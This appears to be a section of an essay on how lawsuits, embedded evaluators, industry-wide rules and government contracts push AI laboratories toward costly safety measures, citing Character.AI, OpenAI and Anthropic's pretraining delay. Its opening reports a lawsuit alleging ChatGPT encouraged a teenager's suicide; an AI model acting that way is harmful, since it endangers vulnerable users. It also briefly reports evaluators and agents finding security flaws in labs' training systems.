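Lawsuits have more clearly influenced products for the public, where victims can be identified. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A week later the company said it would introduce parental controls. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, faced several suits from families, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and proposed federal legislation. In October 2025 it announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

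Parental controls cost little, but Character.AI's decision took away the main product from a whole group of users. That makes it one of the clearer examples of a company withholding a capability at a cost to itself. As in the fairness cases, the pressures arrived together, so we cannot separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the inquiry and the bill. Because families can sue over an injury that has happened but not over a pandemic that a future model might help to cause, lawsuits are likely to make chatbots safer for children long before they affect how laboratories train their most powerful systems.

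### Anthropic's six-week delay

The most recent case fits the pattern least. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches.

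Anthropic was also moving staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following.

The burden that matters here is lost time, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which will recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote in Amodei's essay that TechCrunch reported and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reproduced. The company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened. If the delay caused the rise, investors did not think it would hurt the business. But one morning's trading can't show whether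 it did, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Some of the work would also have been worth doing for selfish reasons. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and a company that sells access to its models has a strong interest in preventing their theft. Compared with security, better alignment brings more of its benefit to people outside the company.

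Anthropic was under pressure too, though not from the law. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The company was also making a political argument, since Amodei described the measures as a demonstration of its belief in the law he wants Congress to pass.

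Because of these pressures, the delay was not purely an act of conscience, but critics in February had thought the same pressures too weak. A reader who expected then that nothing would interfere with the company's plans would have been wrong by November. The delay also contradicts what Anthropic told Axios in August, that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

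Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the delay. The company chose the date and decides whether its progress is good enough. Ally, by contrast, had to obey a consent order. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he gives no amounts.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Compliance reviews in the 1970s changed employers for longer than lawsuits did. If the same holds for AI, repeated inspections should change laboratories for longer than a fine would.

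Laboratories have begun to let inspectors in. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and has started working with some. Amodei says that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. At OpenAI, two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, according to another Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. OpenAI had already used a lot of computing power to run agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses. Those agents had found flaws in almost all the services it still allowed to connect to the outside, such as the ones that record logs and check passwords, but they had evidently missed the ones the two groups found.

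These inspectors have less power than the officers of the 1970s, who could demand changes and threaten an employer's federal contracts. An evaluator invited by a laboratory can report a problem but can't order anyone to fix it. Relman Colfax was in that position at Upstart, and the monitoring ended in an impasse over accuracy.

AI companies may similarly fix the flaws evaluators find but dispute any finding that would hold back a model. The evaluation arrangements are only months old, so there isn't yet enough evidence to confirm this. Amodei's proposed law would remove their main weakness by requiring companies to admit evaluators and allowing government agencies to block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Evaluators backed by that power would be much more like the inspectors who changed American hiring.

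### Costs that fall on every rival

European insurers all stopped pricing by sex on the same day because a court ruling required them to. Laboratories will probably likewise accept more expensive safety measures if their rivals have to adopt them too.

Suppose two laboratories are ready to release models at the same time. If both wait six weeks, each loses $100 million in postponed sales. If only one waits, it loses $600 million, because $500 million of its business goes to the other. The managers of each company would give up $250 million for the safety that six more weeks of work would bring. Neither will wait alone, but both would accept a rule that makes both wait. An informal promise wouldn't be enough, because a laboratory that broke it would be $600 million better off, having avoided the $100 million loss and gained $500 million of its rival's business. That is more than twice what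 its managers would give up for the added safety.

Anthropic's numbers fit this logic. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. Amodei proposes a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The company, the measure and the date are the same, and the main difference is whether rivals would have to wait too. If a laboratory trained such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would take up 12% of the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up half to three-quarters. Its researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so it would lose less speed than those shares suggest.

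Other laboratories have also asked for joint limits. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for laboratories to act collectively and for governments to change the laboratories' incentives. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Axios reports that all the frontier companies have also signed.

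A laboratory gives up little by signing a letter or asking for a law that may never pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei published them, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's progress, and the waiting period would slow that kind of progress. Still, it is notable that laboratories are asking for such limits at all, since European insurers opposed the ban on pricing by sex even though it bound them all equally.

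Early in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI slowed down without such help in August and September, and Anthropic did in November. These delays lasted weeks, while leads in the industry last months, so they are consistent with a weaker claim that a laboratory will slow down alone as long as it doesn't fall too far behind, but will slow down for longer only if its rivals are bound to do the same.

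### The government as a customer

For decades, federal contracts pushed employers to hire more Black workers, but since 2025 they have given employers a reason to cut back on diversity programmes. The government could likewise use AI contracts to reward safety measures or to punish them.

The best-known dispute so far went against a safety measure. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the department labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that it said kept similar limits.

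In the same week, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, a general commitment that might one day have been very expensive. Yet it kept these two narrow limits even though a powerful customer had already threatened a penalty for keeping them. The limits were easy to explain to staff and the public, and dropping them under threat would have been embarrassing, so refusing probably brought Anthropic some goodwill. The pause commitment depended on thresholds that the company could no longer define. Visibility seems to have mattered, as it did at MetLife. A laboratory may find a specific, visible limit easier to defend, even at a cost, than a broad commitment whose breach nobody could prove.
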